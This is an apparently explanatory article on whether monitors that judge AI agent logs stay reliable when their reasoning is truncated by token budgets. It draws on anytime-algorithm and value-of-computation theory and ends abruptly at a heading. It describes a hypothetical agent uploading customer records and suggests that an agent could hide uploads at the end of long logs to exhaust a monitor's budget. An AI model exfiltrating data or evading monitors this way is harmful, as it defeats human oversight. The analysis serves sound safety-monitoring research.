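# Reliability of Oversight Verdicts Forced from Truncated Model Reasoning

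## What a forced verdict is and how systems produce one

A forced verdict is a judgement that a language model gives after the software running it has cut its reasoning short. For example, the model might judge that a piece of code is safe, or that one of two essays is better. Developers now give many such judgements to models that write out their reasoning first. This reasoning costs money and takes time, so the software often limits it, and can require an answer even if the model reaches the limit before it has finished. It is an open question whether that answer deserves as much trust as one the model gives after finishing its reasoning.

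A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Special markers open and close the chain, and whatever follows the closing marker counts as the answer. Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, writes that a chain may contain plans, calculations, checks, failed attempts and self-corrections. Marie reports that chains from Google's Gemma 4 are often under 20,000 tokens, while those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 can easily exceed 100,000.

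An overseer is a model that judges another model's outputs or behaviour. Overseers that flag harmful or suspicious content are called monitors, and those that score answers or pick the better of two are called graders or LLM judges. Graders matter partly because their scores can be used to train models. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an older Qwen model scoring a newer one's responses against reference answers to provide rewards for training.

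Suppose a company lets a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, repair a failing test in a payments program. The agent's log has 40 steps, and at step 31 the agent uploads a file of customer records to an outside address. A monitor reads the log and must answer "harmful" or "harmless". With no limit on its reasoning, it would write 1,600 tokens, check the address against the project's settings, find no match and answer "harmful". But its reasoning budget, the maximum number of tokens it may use for reasoning, is 1,000. At token 1,000 it has found nothing wrong with the first 30 steps and has only begun a sentence about the upload, "The upload at step 31 goes to an address that".

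### Why overseers have budgets

NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, a manual page for the company's model-serving software, gives delay and cost as the reasons to cap reasoning. Both matter greatly for a monitor, because its work grows with the traffic it watches. If a company's agents produce 100,000 logs a day and the monitor spends 20,000 tokens on each, the company pays for two billion reasoning tokens daily. A budget of 1,000 tokens per log would limit the total to 100 million. Delay is a separate problem when the monitor has to approve an action before the agent may take it, since the agent must wait while the monitor reasons.

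Some models also fail to stop reasoning on their own. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two small Qwen reasoning models that, on many prompts, never wrote the closing marker and kept reasoning until they filled the available space. The testers imposed a budget of 32,000 tokens, which they call generous but arbitrary. Without some cap, such a model used as a monitor would never return a verdict on part of its traffic.

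The obvious alternative, asking the model to be brief, is unreliable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not keep to a token limit stated in the prompt when solving problems from a US mathematics competition. Commercial providers offer effort levels, such as "low" or "high", which guide how much a model reasons without setting a token limit. NVIDIA describes its low-effort setting as a "soft, advisory hint" that leaves the total unbounded. Anyone who needs a guaranteed limit has to enforce it from outside the model.

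### Closing the reasoning and asking for the answer

Enforcement from outside is usually called budget forcing. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *s1*, where they were looking for the simplest way to control how long a model reasons. When the chain reached the maximum length, they appended the end-of-thinking marker and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:", so that the model would give its current best answer. When the model tried to stop earlier than they wanted, they suppressed the marker and appended "Wait" to make it continue. The term still covers both shortening and lengthening, as in Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul's *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*. Only shortening produces forced verdicts, though much of the literature on budget forcing concerns lengthening.

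The original method needs no special software. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), the researchers first called the model with a token cap. If the chain reached the cap, they called the model again with the truncated text, followed by the end marker and "Final Answer:", for the model to continue.

Serving software, which runs a model and handles requests to it, now does this within a single call. *Reasoning Outputs*, a manual page for the widely used open-source package vLLM, describes a thinking budget that applies to each request. When the number of tokens after the opening marker reaches the budget, vLLM overrides the model's probabilities so that the next token can only be the closing marker. The model then writes its answer. If it opens a second block of reasoning, vLLM closes that block at once.

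In the invented case, the monitor's reasoning now ends at "an address that", followed by the closing marker and a demand for a verdict. The text before that point includes thirty steps' worth of reassurance and only half a sentence about the upload. Suppose the monitor answers "harmless".

Small details of the software could have changed this. NVIDIA's version gives the model extra tokens, by default a tenth of the budget, if it has not yet reached a line break, so that it can finish its sentence. With 100 more tokens, the monitor might have written that the address appears nowhere in the project's settings, and the verdict might have been reversed. PaddlePaddle, another serving package, forces a line break and then the closing marker, without an extension.

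The model usually gets no warning that its reasoning will be cut off. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models on quick decisions about images, video and the like, the model does not see its token budget. *ThinkJev* (2026) explains that, with the same random seed, a model that cannot see its budget writes the same first 500 tokens whether the budget is 500 or 4,000. Researchers can therefore generate one long chain of reasoning, cut copies of it at many points, and find the answer that each budget would have forced. This method does not work if the prompt mentions the budget, because the model may then reason differently from the start.

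### Adding a sentence that tells the model to conclude

A closing marker that appears alone in mid-sentence is odd text for a model to continue from, so many systems add a transition. The Qwen Team inserts a statement in the model's voice before the marker, which mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The team says it did not explicitly train the model to answer from incomplete reasoning, which is the skill a forced verdict relies on. The ability emerged after training on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. Marie writes that forced closing in general creates reasoning traces unlike those the model saw in training.

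The model also reads the inserted sentence before it answers, so the sentence can influence the answer. "I have to give the solution now" might push a monitor toward whichever label seems like the safe default. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret the words "some" and "or", included a control for this. It tested both Qwen's sentence and a cap that appended only the closing marker, to separate the effect of less reasoning from the effect of apparent time pressure. The format around an empty chain can also affect accuracy. In *S1Arena-MM*, several models that received their reasoning-mode prompt with no reasoning in it were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video than the same models with reasoning switched off.

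A user of llama.cpp, software for running models on ordinary computers, complained in the project's *Feature Request* (2026) that the wrap-up message arrives exactly at the limit, leaving no tokens in which to act on it. The user called the result truncation with a "cosmetic suffix" and asked for the message to come earlier. The monitor does get no chance to finish checking the address, but "cosmetic" is perhaps too strong, since the message still shapes the answer that follows.

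### Restricting the next token to the allowed labels

After closing the reasoning, the software can also use constrained decoding for the answer, which lets the model select only tokens that fit a permitted format. Forcing the end marker works the same way, with only one token permitted.

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, use a close relative of this method for quick decisions over a fixed list of options. They cut any chain that exceeds its budget, append the words "Best answer:" and an opening bracket, and compute the probability that the model would continue with each option's number. If $s_k$ is the logarithm of that probability for option $k$, the reported probability is

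$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The same readout works with no reasoning at all, a common arrangement for graders.

The method is attractive because it guarantees a readable verdict, but the division in the formula discards the total probability on the permitted labels. Suppose that when its reasoning is cut off, the monitor gives probability 0.02 to "harmful", 0.01 to "harmless" and 0.97 to everything else, mostly words that would continue the analysis. The software reports "harmful" with a probability of two thirds. This looks moderately confident, although the model had a 97% chance of writing something other than a verdict. A system could record the total probability on the permitted labels (here 0.03) next to the verdict and treat a low total as a warning.

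### Stopping with no verdict, and what the cap covers

Finally, the software may stop generation at the limit without requesting a verdict. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that its output cap covers both reasoning and the visible answer, and that a response that hits the cap comes back with the status "incomplete", possibly before any visible text exists. The customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first experimenting with these models. Under a total cap of 1,000 tokens, the invented monitor would return an empty string, and the company using it would have to decide in its own code how to interpret that. Some pipelines silently replace such a missing verdict with a default score.

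A token cap on reasoning alone leaves room for an answer after the cut, whereas reasoning can use up all of a cap that also covers the answer. vLLM applies only general limits, such as the total cap, unless someone sets a thinking budget, and Huawei Cloud's *Reasoning Outputs* describes a setting that excludes reasoning from the total. Commercial providers seem to be phasing out the fixed reasoning budget. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models no longer support one and instead adjust how much they reason, guided by an effort level. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, describes the token limit that remains as a hard limit on reasoning and response combined. A company that builds its monitor on such a model should worry more about missing verdicts than about forced ones.

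In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost on mathematics problems when reasoning and the final answer share a token cap. They define the truncation rate at budget $b$ as the probability that a chain's natural length exceeds $b$. On 500 competition problems, they compared two pipelines that both sent hard questions to a reasoning pass. One used a shared cap, while the other handed the unfinished chain to a separate answering pass with its own allowance. The separate allowance added 12.2 percentage points of accuracy at 2,048 tokens, where the truncation rate was 91%, and 2.2 points at 4,096 tokens, where it was 55%. These gains suggest that unfinished chains contain usable information, at least in mathematics.

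The cuts described so far are in the overseer's own reasoning, but the material it reads can also be cut off. If the coding agent had a token budget too, its logged reasoning might break off just before the upload. A monitor with unlimited tokens could then read the whole log and still not find the agent's stated motive, so a larger budget for the monitor would not help. Its verdict would be natural, because it ended its reasoning by itself, but based on incomplete evidence.

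### Measuring a forced verdict

Suppose the company tests its monitor on 1,000 logs, 50 of which it knows to be harmful. Accuracy is the share of all logs that the monitor judges correctly. Recall is the share of harmful logs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless logs it flags. Accuracy alone is nearly useless when harm is rare, because a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate on this test but has a recall of zero. In the invented results below, 200 chains reach the budget, so the truncation rate is 20%.

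| | Natural verdicts | Forced verdicts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful logs flagged | 20 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless logs flagged | 2 of 780 | 17 of 170 | 19 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 99.75% | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| Recall | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 10% | 2% |

The right-hand column looks respectable, but it doesn't show that every missed attack was a forced verdict. Nie and colleagues found a far wider gap in real data. With a shared cap of 512 tokens on school arithmetic problems, a Qwen model finished 37.4% of its chains and got 99.0% of those right, compared with 31.8% of the truncated ones. The cut does not account for the whole gap, because easy problems need less reasoning and the chains that finish are therefore disproportionately from easy problems. The truncated answers also weren't forced in the sense used above. The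 researchers' software searched the unfinished text for something like an answer and, if it found nothing, took the last number in the text.

A company might want to know whether a forced verdict is correct, and also whether it matches the verdict that full reasoning would have given. A forced verdict can be correct without matching, because full reasoning is sometimes wrong. For example, a monitor cut off at 1,000 tokens may correctly flag an upload that it would have wrongly excused by token 1,600. To check correctness, the company needs logs whose true status is known. It can check the match on live traffic, without labels, by running the monitor again with a larger token budget, though chance variation between runs will produce some disagreement by itself.

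The written reasons may not explain a forced verdict, even when the verdict is correct. Suppose the monitor, cut off after thirty reassuring steps, had answered "harmful". That verdict would be correct and would match the full chain's, but a human reviewer who opened the record would find an argument for the opposite conclusion. The reviewer could not tell whether the model had already noticed the upload or had merely guessed. Comparing verdicts doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning, so someone has to alter that reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

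## Theory: when an interrupted computation gives a usable result

The monitor in the invented case answered "harmless" at token 1,000 of a chain that needed 1,600. Researchers in planning and robotics studied similar interruptions of searches and image analyses in the 1980s. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The objects are placed on the belt at irregular intervals, so the time available varies, and the robot needs a procedure that gives a tolerable answer quickly and a better one if it has longer.

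Dean and Boddy named such procedures anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm can pause and resume with negligible overhead, returns some answer whenever someone stops it, and improves its answers in a "well-behaved manner" with time. For example, a program planning a delivery route might start with any route that visits every address, then look for swaps that shorten it. It has a valid route after one second and probably a shorter one after a minute.

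Budget forcing lets a reasoning model return an answer at any point, but this doesn't imply that the answers reliably improve with time.

### Performance profiles and the properties of an anytime algorithm

A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of an algorithm's result for each amount of time or tokens used. Dean and Boddy distinguished several shapes, including diminishing returns, where quality rises steeply and then flattens, and "one-shot improvement", where the result is worth nothing until some time $T$ and has its full value from then on. They assumed that a one-shot procedure outputs "do nothing" until $T$.

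On the invented log, the monitor's profile is close to one-shot, with $T$ near 1,600 tokens. But a monitor forced to answer early outputs "harmless" rather than "do nothing". It would use the same word after a complete check, so readers can't tell from the verdict whether the monitor did the check.

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys anytime algorithms and lists the properties designers want from them. The route planner has most of these properties.

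| Property | What it requires | In the route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quality | Someone can work out how good a result is | Compare the route with the shortest one |
| Recognisable quality | The program can work this out as it runs | Add up the route's length |
| Monotonic improvement | More time never makes the result worse | Keep the shortest route so far |
| Consistency | Quality tracks time closely enough to predict | Similar maps give similar gains |
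| Diminishing returns | The largest gains come early | The obvious swaps come first |
| Interruptibility | Stopping at any moment yields an answer | A complete route always exists |

Recognisable quality can also ensure monotonic improvement. A program that can identify its best result can keep and return it, even if later attempts are worse.

### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

The route planner is an interruptible algorithm, meaning that its user may stop it without warning. Many useful programs aren't interruptible. A contract algorithm, for example, takes its running time as an input. Suppose one computes a forecast on a grid. Given ten seconds, it picks a grid coarse enough to finish in that time. If the user stops it after five, it has computed only half the grid and has no forecast to return. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Contract Scheduling with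 Distributional and Multiple Advice* that a contract algorithm may return a meaningless result if someone queries it before the agreed time.

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to build an interruptible system out of a contract algorithm. The system runs the algorithm with a small budget, then reruns it, doubling the budget each time. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest finished run. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) explains that the worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the system has spent the time but doesn't yet have the result. The losses for runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 thousand tokens are as follows.

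| Interruption just before the end of | Tokens spent | Longest finished run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 2,000-token run | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| the 4,000-token run | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 |
| the 8,000-token run | 15,000 | 4,000 | 3.75 |
| the 16,000-token run | 31,000 | 8,000 | 3.875 |

In units of the first run, run $n$ has length $2^{n-1}$, and the first $n$ runs together take $2^n-1$. Just before run $n$ ends, the longest finished run has length $2^{n-2}$, so the ratio is

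$$\frac{2^n-1}{2^{n-2}} = 4-\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}.$$

This ratio approaches but never reaches four. So after the first run finishes, an interruption at any time $t$ leaves a result at least as good as the contract algorithm would have produced with a budget of $t/4$, provided larger budgets never make its results worse.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is $c$ times as long as the one before, the same sum gives a worst ratio of $c^2/(c-1)$. Its minimum is 4, at $c=2$, and it rises to 4.5 at both $c=1.5$ and $c=3$. Slower growth wastes time on many short runs that later ones replace, and faster growth risks losing one very long unfinished run.

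Irregular schedules can't do better either, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved. Bernstein and colleagues give a more general argument, which is short for a single processor. Let $H_k$ be the total length of the first $k$ runs, each longer than the last, and let $R$ be the schedule's worst ratio. Just before run $k+2$ ends, the system has spent $H_{k+2}$ and its longest finished run has length $H_{k+1}-H_k$, so

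$$H_{k+2} \le R\,(H_{k+1}-H_k).$$

Let $P_k = H_{k+1}/H_k$ be the factor by which the total grows. Dividing by $H_{k+1}$ gives $P_{k+1} \le R(1-1/P_k)$. If $P_{k+1} \ge P_k$ for some $k$, then setting $c=P_{k+1}$ gives $R \ge c^2/(c-1)$, which is at least 4. Otherwise, $P_k$ decreases at every step and converges to a limit, and the same bound holds with the limit in place of $c$. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of four. With two processors running in parallel, the best ratio drops to about 2.6.

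Knowing the deadline helps too. If the interruption comes at exactly 15,000 tokens, the 8,000-token run is complete and the ratio is about 1.9. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that a schedule can guarantee a ratio of 2 when a prediction of the stopping time is correct, and still guarantee 4 when it is wrong. But the gain is fragile. If the interruption comes even one token before 15,000, the best finished run is the 4,000-token one and the ratio is back near 4.

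A company that sets its monitor's budget knows the stopping time exactly, so it would need to run a contract algorithm only once, with no loss.

### How a reasoning overseer compares

The software usually doesn't tell the model its token budget, so the model can't plan for it as a contract algorithm would. The monitor in the invented example worked through the log from step 1 as if it had unlimited tokens. If it had known its budget was 1,000 tokens, it could have used 25 on each of the 40 steps, or started with the steps that send data outside the company.

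Stating the limit in the prompt is not enough to create a contract, since a model may ignore it, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Announcing a deadline partway through can also fail. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted requests to answer faster into unfinished reasoning chains on mathematics and programming problems. On the harder problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, a behavior the researchers call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Developers can instead train models to work within budgets, as in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026), where the training objective rewards correct answers across a range of budgets.

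The doubling construction relies on the algorithm planning differently for each budget. It doesn't help a model that doesn't know its budget, because a longer run with the same random seed just extends the shorter one.

A yes-or-no verdict also has no degrees of quality. A delivery route can be 10% too long, but a verdict of "harmless" is wrong if the log contains an attack. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) scored trip plans by the share of constraints each plan met, so an unfinished plan could earn partial credit. It scored answers to mathematics and science questions only as right or wrong, which gives a smooth curve only when averaged over many answers. A monitor could report a probability of harm instead of a label, which would at least allow degrees.

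Even with probabilities, answers can improve on average while getting worse in some cases. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, tested this on an image classifier that can answer after any of several processing stages. Its average accuracy rose at every stage, but for about 30% of the test images, it had the right label at one stage and a wrong label at a later one. For about a quarter of the test images, the probability of the right label fell by at least 0.5 at some point. For one image, that probability was about 75% at the second stage, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the end.

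The average can still rise because more images go from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The stages in this experiment are network layers, not written steps, so the percentages don't apply to chains of thought. But an overseer's accuracy curve could hide similar reversals.

The route planner avoids reversals by keeping its best result, but an overseer can't easily do that because it can't see how good a verdict is when the model gives it. Jazbec and colleagues used the classifier's confidence as a stand-in for quality and kept the most confident answer so far, which they found worked well in practice. It is less clear whether this would work for a forced verdict, since reading only the permitted labels can inflate the monitor's apparent confidence.

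Some evaluations avoid the problem by using the answer key. Zhang and colleagues summarise each model with an "Anytime Index", the area under its quality curve, scaled from 0 to 100. At each budget, the index uses the best average score the model has reached so far. With ordinary prompting on a set of hard science questions, GPT-oss-20B scored 28.4% at the largest budget and averaged 43.5% across all budgets, so it must have done better with fewer tokens. Its index was 58.2. The index reasonably summarises how soon a model reaches its best score, but a company that runs the model to the largest budget without an answer key gets the 28.4% score.

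The remaining property is interruptibility. Software can always force an answer, but the model may keep reasoning while it writes one. Wu and colleagues found that models stopped early on hard problems often went on reasoning inside the answer, which was sometimes ten times as long as after full reasoning. Demanding the final answer immediately tended to shorten it on mathematics problems but also reduced accuracy. On programming problems it had little effect, because the models often reasoned in the comments of their code. A monitor restricted to one label cannot continue reasoning this way, so with the same budget of 1,000 tokens it does less computation than a monitor that may write a paragraph first.

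### What would have to be measured

An overseer could still be interruptible in practice. Wu and colleagues found that, on average, reasoning models behave almost like anytime algorithms in mathematics and programming, with a few exceptions. Showing that an overseer does too would require evidence from oversight tasks, and a single curve of accuracy against budget would not be enough.

This is partly because the curve combines verdicts of different kinds. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, point out that at any budget a response is correct, incorrect or still unfinished. Accuracy among finished responses is measured on a group that changes as the budget grows. Responses to the same question can also fall into all three categories. When they asked one model repeatedly for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, one response gave the correct answer, 97, after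 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and a third was still testing primes at the 4,096-token limit.

Forcing turns the unfinished responses into verdicts, so their accuracy needs a separate term. Let $F(b)$ be the probability that a chain has finished with a correct verdict by budget $b$, $U(b)$ the probability that it is still unfinished, and $q(b)$ the stop-now accuracy of the unfinished chains, meaning the probability that a verdict forced at that point is correct. Overall accuracy is then

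$$A(b) = F(b) + U(b)\,q(b).$$

In the invented test of 1,000 logs, $F$ was 79.8%, $U$ was 20% and $q$ was 86.5%, so $A$ was 97.1%. Suppose the company doubles the budget and only 5% of chains are then unfinished. Natural verdicts are 99% accurate, but $q$ falls to 70% because the chains still running come from the hardest logs. Overall accuracy rises to about 97.6%, even though forced verdicts are much less trustworthy than before. A company that looked only at $A$ would conclude that its monitor handles interruption well.

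To measure $q$ directly, the company could take logs whose true status it knows, generate several full chains for each, cut copies at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and force a verdict at every cut. It should report recall and the false positive rate separately for the forced verdicts. It could use the same data to count the chains that gave a correct verdict at one cut and a wrong one at a later cut. It could also check whether confident forced verdicts are correct more often than unconfident ones, which is the closest a yes-or-no verdict can come to having recognisable quality. It should also count the tokens the model writes after each cut, in case the model continues its reasoning in the answer.

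### Using an average profile for a single verdict

A defender of forced verdicts could reply that this asks too much, since performance profiles have usually been averages and engineers used them anyway. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein) describes the traditional profile as an expectation over many instances, often more than a thousand. A company also needs an average to choose a budget. If forced verdicts have a recall of 67%, and 300 harmful logs a year reach the cap, the company can expect to miss about 100 of them and decide whether a larger budget is worth the money.

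The reply is right about budgets, but an average is much weaker support for any particular verdict. A stop-now accuracy of 86.5% could mean that every log has an 86.5% chance of a correct forced verdict, or that the monitor always judges 86.5% of the logs correctly and always fails on the rest. Running the monitor many times on each log would distinguish these cases.

Svegliato and colleagues list poor fit to individual instances among the drawbacks of traditional profiles, and their experiments suggest how much it reduces performance. They had programs search for short tours of up to 90 cities and compared rules for deciding when to stop, scoring each rule by the quality of the tour minus a penalty for the time used. At 90 cities, the better of two rules based on an average profile lost 3.65% of the achievable score, while a comparable rule that extrapolated from the current run's progress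 lost 1.39%. But using that rule requires measuring the quality of the current solution during the run, and a monitor's verdict provides no equivalent measurement.

A profile also applies only to the system and cases used to build it. Svegliato and colleagues note that any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system requires a new profile, and that the profile is built on instances from a predicted distribution, which may differ from the real one. An agent could deliberately create such a difference for a safety monitor. If it saved its uploads for the end of long, dull logs, the monitor would run out of tokens before reaching them, and recall on those logs could be far below 67%.

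## Theory: when more reasoning is worth its cost

In the invented case, the monitor was 600 tokens short of finishing its reasoning when the software cut it off. Whether the company should have paid for those tokens depends on how likely they were to change the verdict and how much a better verdict is worth. With a performance profile, the company can answer this only for the average log. In the late 1980s, researchers worked out how to answer it for a single decision, using the same theory used to calculate the value of a medical test.

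### The value of computation

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) splits the net value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the benefit of knowing more about the problem. The inference-related value covers the drawbacks of getting that knowledge, such as delay or a doctor's difficulty in following the program's reasons. If delay is harmful enough, a rough answer now can be worth more than an exact answer later.

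Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Let $b$ be the agent's present beliefs and $U(a \mid b)$ the expected utility of action $a$ given those beliefs. If the agent starts with computation $c$ and stops after $N$ steps that cost $\kappa$ each, then

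$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a\mid b_N)-\kappa N\big]-\max_a U(a\mid b).$$

The last term is what the agent would get by acting at once. $N$ is random because the agent decides after each step whether to go on. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, gives the ideal rule, which is to keep performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act.

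In the formula, a computation that can't affect the action has no benefit. If a monitor will flag a log whatever it finds next, more reasoning won't change the verdict, though it might produce a better explanation for a human reviewer.

It also implies that more computing never hurts, apart from the time and compute it uses. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly can always stick with the action it already preferred, so on average its best action after learning something is at least as good as before. Language models don't always update their beliefs correctly, as the experiments below show.

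### Where further reasoning is worth most

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the theory to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program is calculating the probability that she is in respiratory failure, and someone must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Treating her needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while failing to treat her could lead to cardiac arrest. The utilities of each combination of treatment and condition determine a threshold probability $p^*$ above which treatment is the better choice.

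A monitor's decision has the same structure. Suppose a missed harm costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 5 and a correct verdict costs nothing. If the probability of harm is $p$, answering "harmless" has an expected cost of $100p$ and answering "harmful" has an expected cost of $5(1-p)$. These are equal at

$$p^*=\frac{5}{100+5}\approx 4.8\%.$$

So the monitor should flag a log even if it thinks the log is 90% likely to be harmless.

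Suppose further reasoning could establish for certain whether the log is harmful. The expected loss from error would fall to zero, so the reasoning is worth the current expected loss of the better of the two verdicts, $\min\{100p,\,5(1-p)\}$.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of "harmless" | Expected cost of "harmful" | Better verdict now | Worth of perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | harmless | 1 |
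| 4% | 4 | 4.8 | harmless | 4 |
| 4.8% | 4.76 | 4.76 | either | 4.76 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | harmful | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | harmful | 2.5 |

Perfect reasoning is most valuable when $p$ is exactly at the threshold. Below the threshold, its value rises with $p$ because a miss becomes more likely. Above the threshold, its value falls as $p$ increases, because the monitor would flag the log anyway and a false alarm becomes less likely.

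Reasoning is worth less at 50%, where the monitor is most uncertain, than at 4%. At 50% the right verdict is already clear given how harmful each kind of error is, and more reasoning can at most prevent a false alarm. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes the general point that information gain matches the one-step value of a computation under log loss, a standard score for probability forecasts, but not under decision losses in general. A company that gave its monitor extra tokens whenever it seemed unsure would therefore use many of them on logs where more reasoning is worth little.

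The value of perfect reasoning is only an upper bound on the value of real reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of perfect computation more modestly, as the value of instantly knowing the probability the program would output if it finished, which needn't be zero or one. Suppose a monitor at 20% would finish at 10% with probability 0.8 and at 60% with probability 0.2. Both are above the 4.8% threshold, so the monitor would flag the log either way, and finishing its reasoning would be worth nothing.

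Probably the best theoretical defence of forced verdicts is that a monitor doesn't need to finish its reasoning if the rest can't move its estimate across the decision threshold. In the hospital example, the program maintained upper and lower bounds on the probability of respiratory failure, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues found that, for sample cases, the calculation could cross the decision threshold well before it finished.

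The defence requires a monitor whose probabilities are meaningful around 5%, and software that uses the right threshold. Software that picks the more likely label has a threshold of 50%, so it calls a log with a 20% probability of harm "harmless", at an expected loss of 20. Lowering the threshold to 4.8% changes the verdict to "harmful" and reduces the expected loss to 4. This reduction needs no extra tokens and is four times the further reduction that perfect reasoning could achieve.

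Delay can also change the threshold. Horvitz and colleagues model the benefit of treating respiratory failure as declining with time, until treatment is no better than doing nothing. A flag that arrives before an upload might prevent all 100 units of damage, while one that arrives afterwards might prevent only 20. The late flag is worth raising only if $20p$ exceeds $5(1-p)$, so the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%. A monitor that reasons for too long may therefore reach a probability that would have justified a flag at the start but no longer does.

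### Looking only one step ahead

Calculating the value of a computation exactly means considering every sequence of steps that might follow. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used a simplification called the single-step assumption, which values each step as if it were the last one before acting:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a\mid b_1)\big]-\kappa-\max_a U(a\mid b).$$

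They showed that the assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program, which relied on it, still soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions.

The problem arises when no single step can change the decision but several together can. Suppose the monitor's estimated probability of harm is 20% and two checks remain: whether the upload address appears in the project's settings, and whether an engineer asked for the upload. Each check costs 0.5 units. A harmless log always passes both, while a harmful log has an independent one-in-three chance of passing each.

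| Plan | Probability of harm if every check passes | Verdict if every check passes | Expected cost of errors | Expected cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 20% | harmful | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| One check, then answer | 7.7% | harmful | 4.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Second check if the first passes | 2.7% | harmless | 2.22 | 0.93 | 3.16 |

A failed check proves harm, but the monitor was going to flag the log anyway. One passed check lowers the probability of harm to 7.7%, which is still above the threshold. Neither result of a single check can change the verdict, so a monitor that looks only one step ahead will answer "harmful" immediately. Planning for two checks would have saved 0.84 units, because two passes lower the probability to 2.7% and the monitor can then clear the log.

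After one pass, the value of perfect reasoning rises from 4 to 4.6 because the log is now closer to the threshold. Even a monitor that looks only one step ahead would now perform the second check, which costs 0.5 units and saves an expected 2.05, but such a monitor never performs the first. A reasoning budget that ends between the two checks is worse than not starting, because the company pays for the first check and gets the same verdict it would have had without it.

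*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it performs another computation, the optimal policy does too. Stopping is safe if the rule would also stop in every state that could follow. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would continue after one pass.

They also measured the loss in simulations where a program sampled evidence about 25 options before choosing one. As the penalty for each sample shrank, the one-step rule's results stopped improving, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. A rule that looked many steps ahead, but only at evidence about one option at a time, did much better.

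They also show that the expected number of steps under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. For the monitor at 20%, perfect information is worth 4 units. If a step is 100 tokens and costs 0.1 units, the optimal policy uses at most 40 steps, or 4,000 tokens, on average.

This doesn't justify a fixed cap of 4,000 tokens. Hay and colleagues give an example in which evidence for and against an option can keep cancelling out, so collecting more remains worthwhile for an arbitrarily long time, although very long runs are very unlikely. In such a problem, any fixed cap will sometimes cut off reasoning that was still worth continuing.

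Deciding whether to continue reasoning also takes computation. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that this overhead can be significant and suggested doing some of the analysis offline. A reasoning budget is a crude version of this approach that sets one limit in advance for all logs.

### When continuing can make an answer worse

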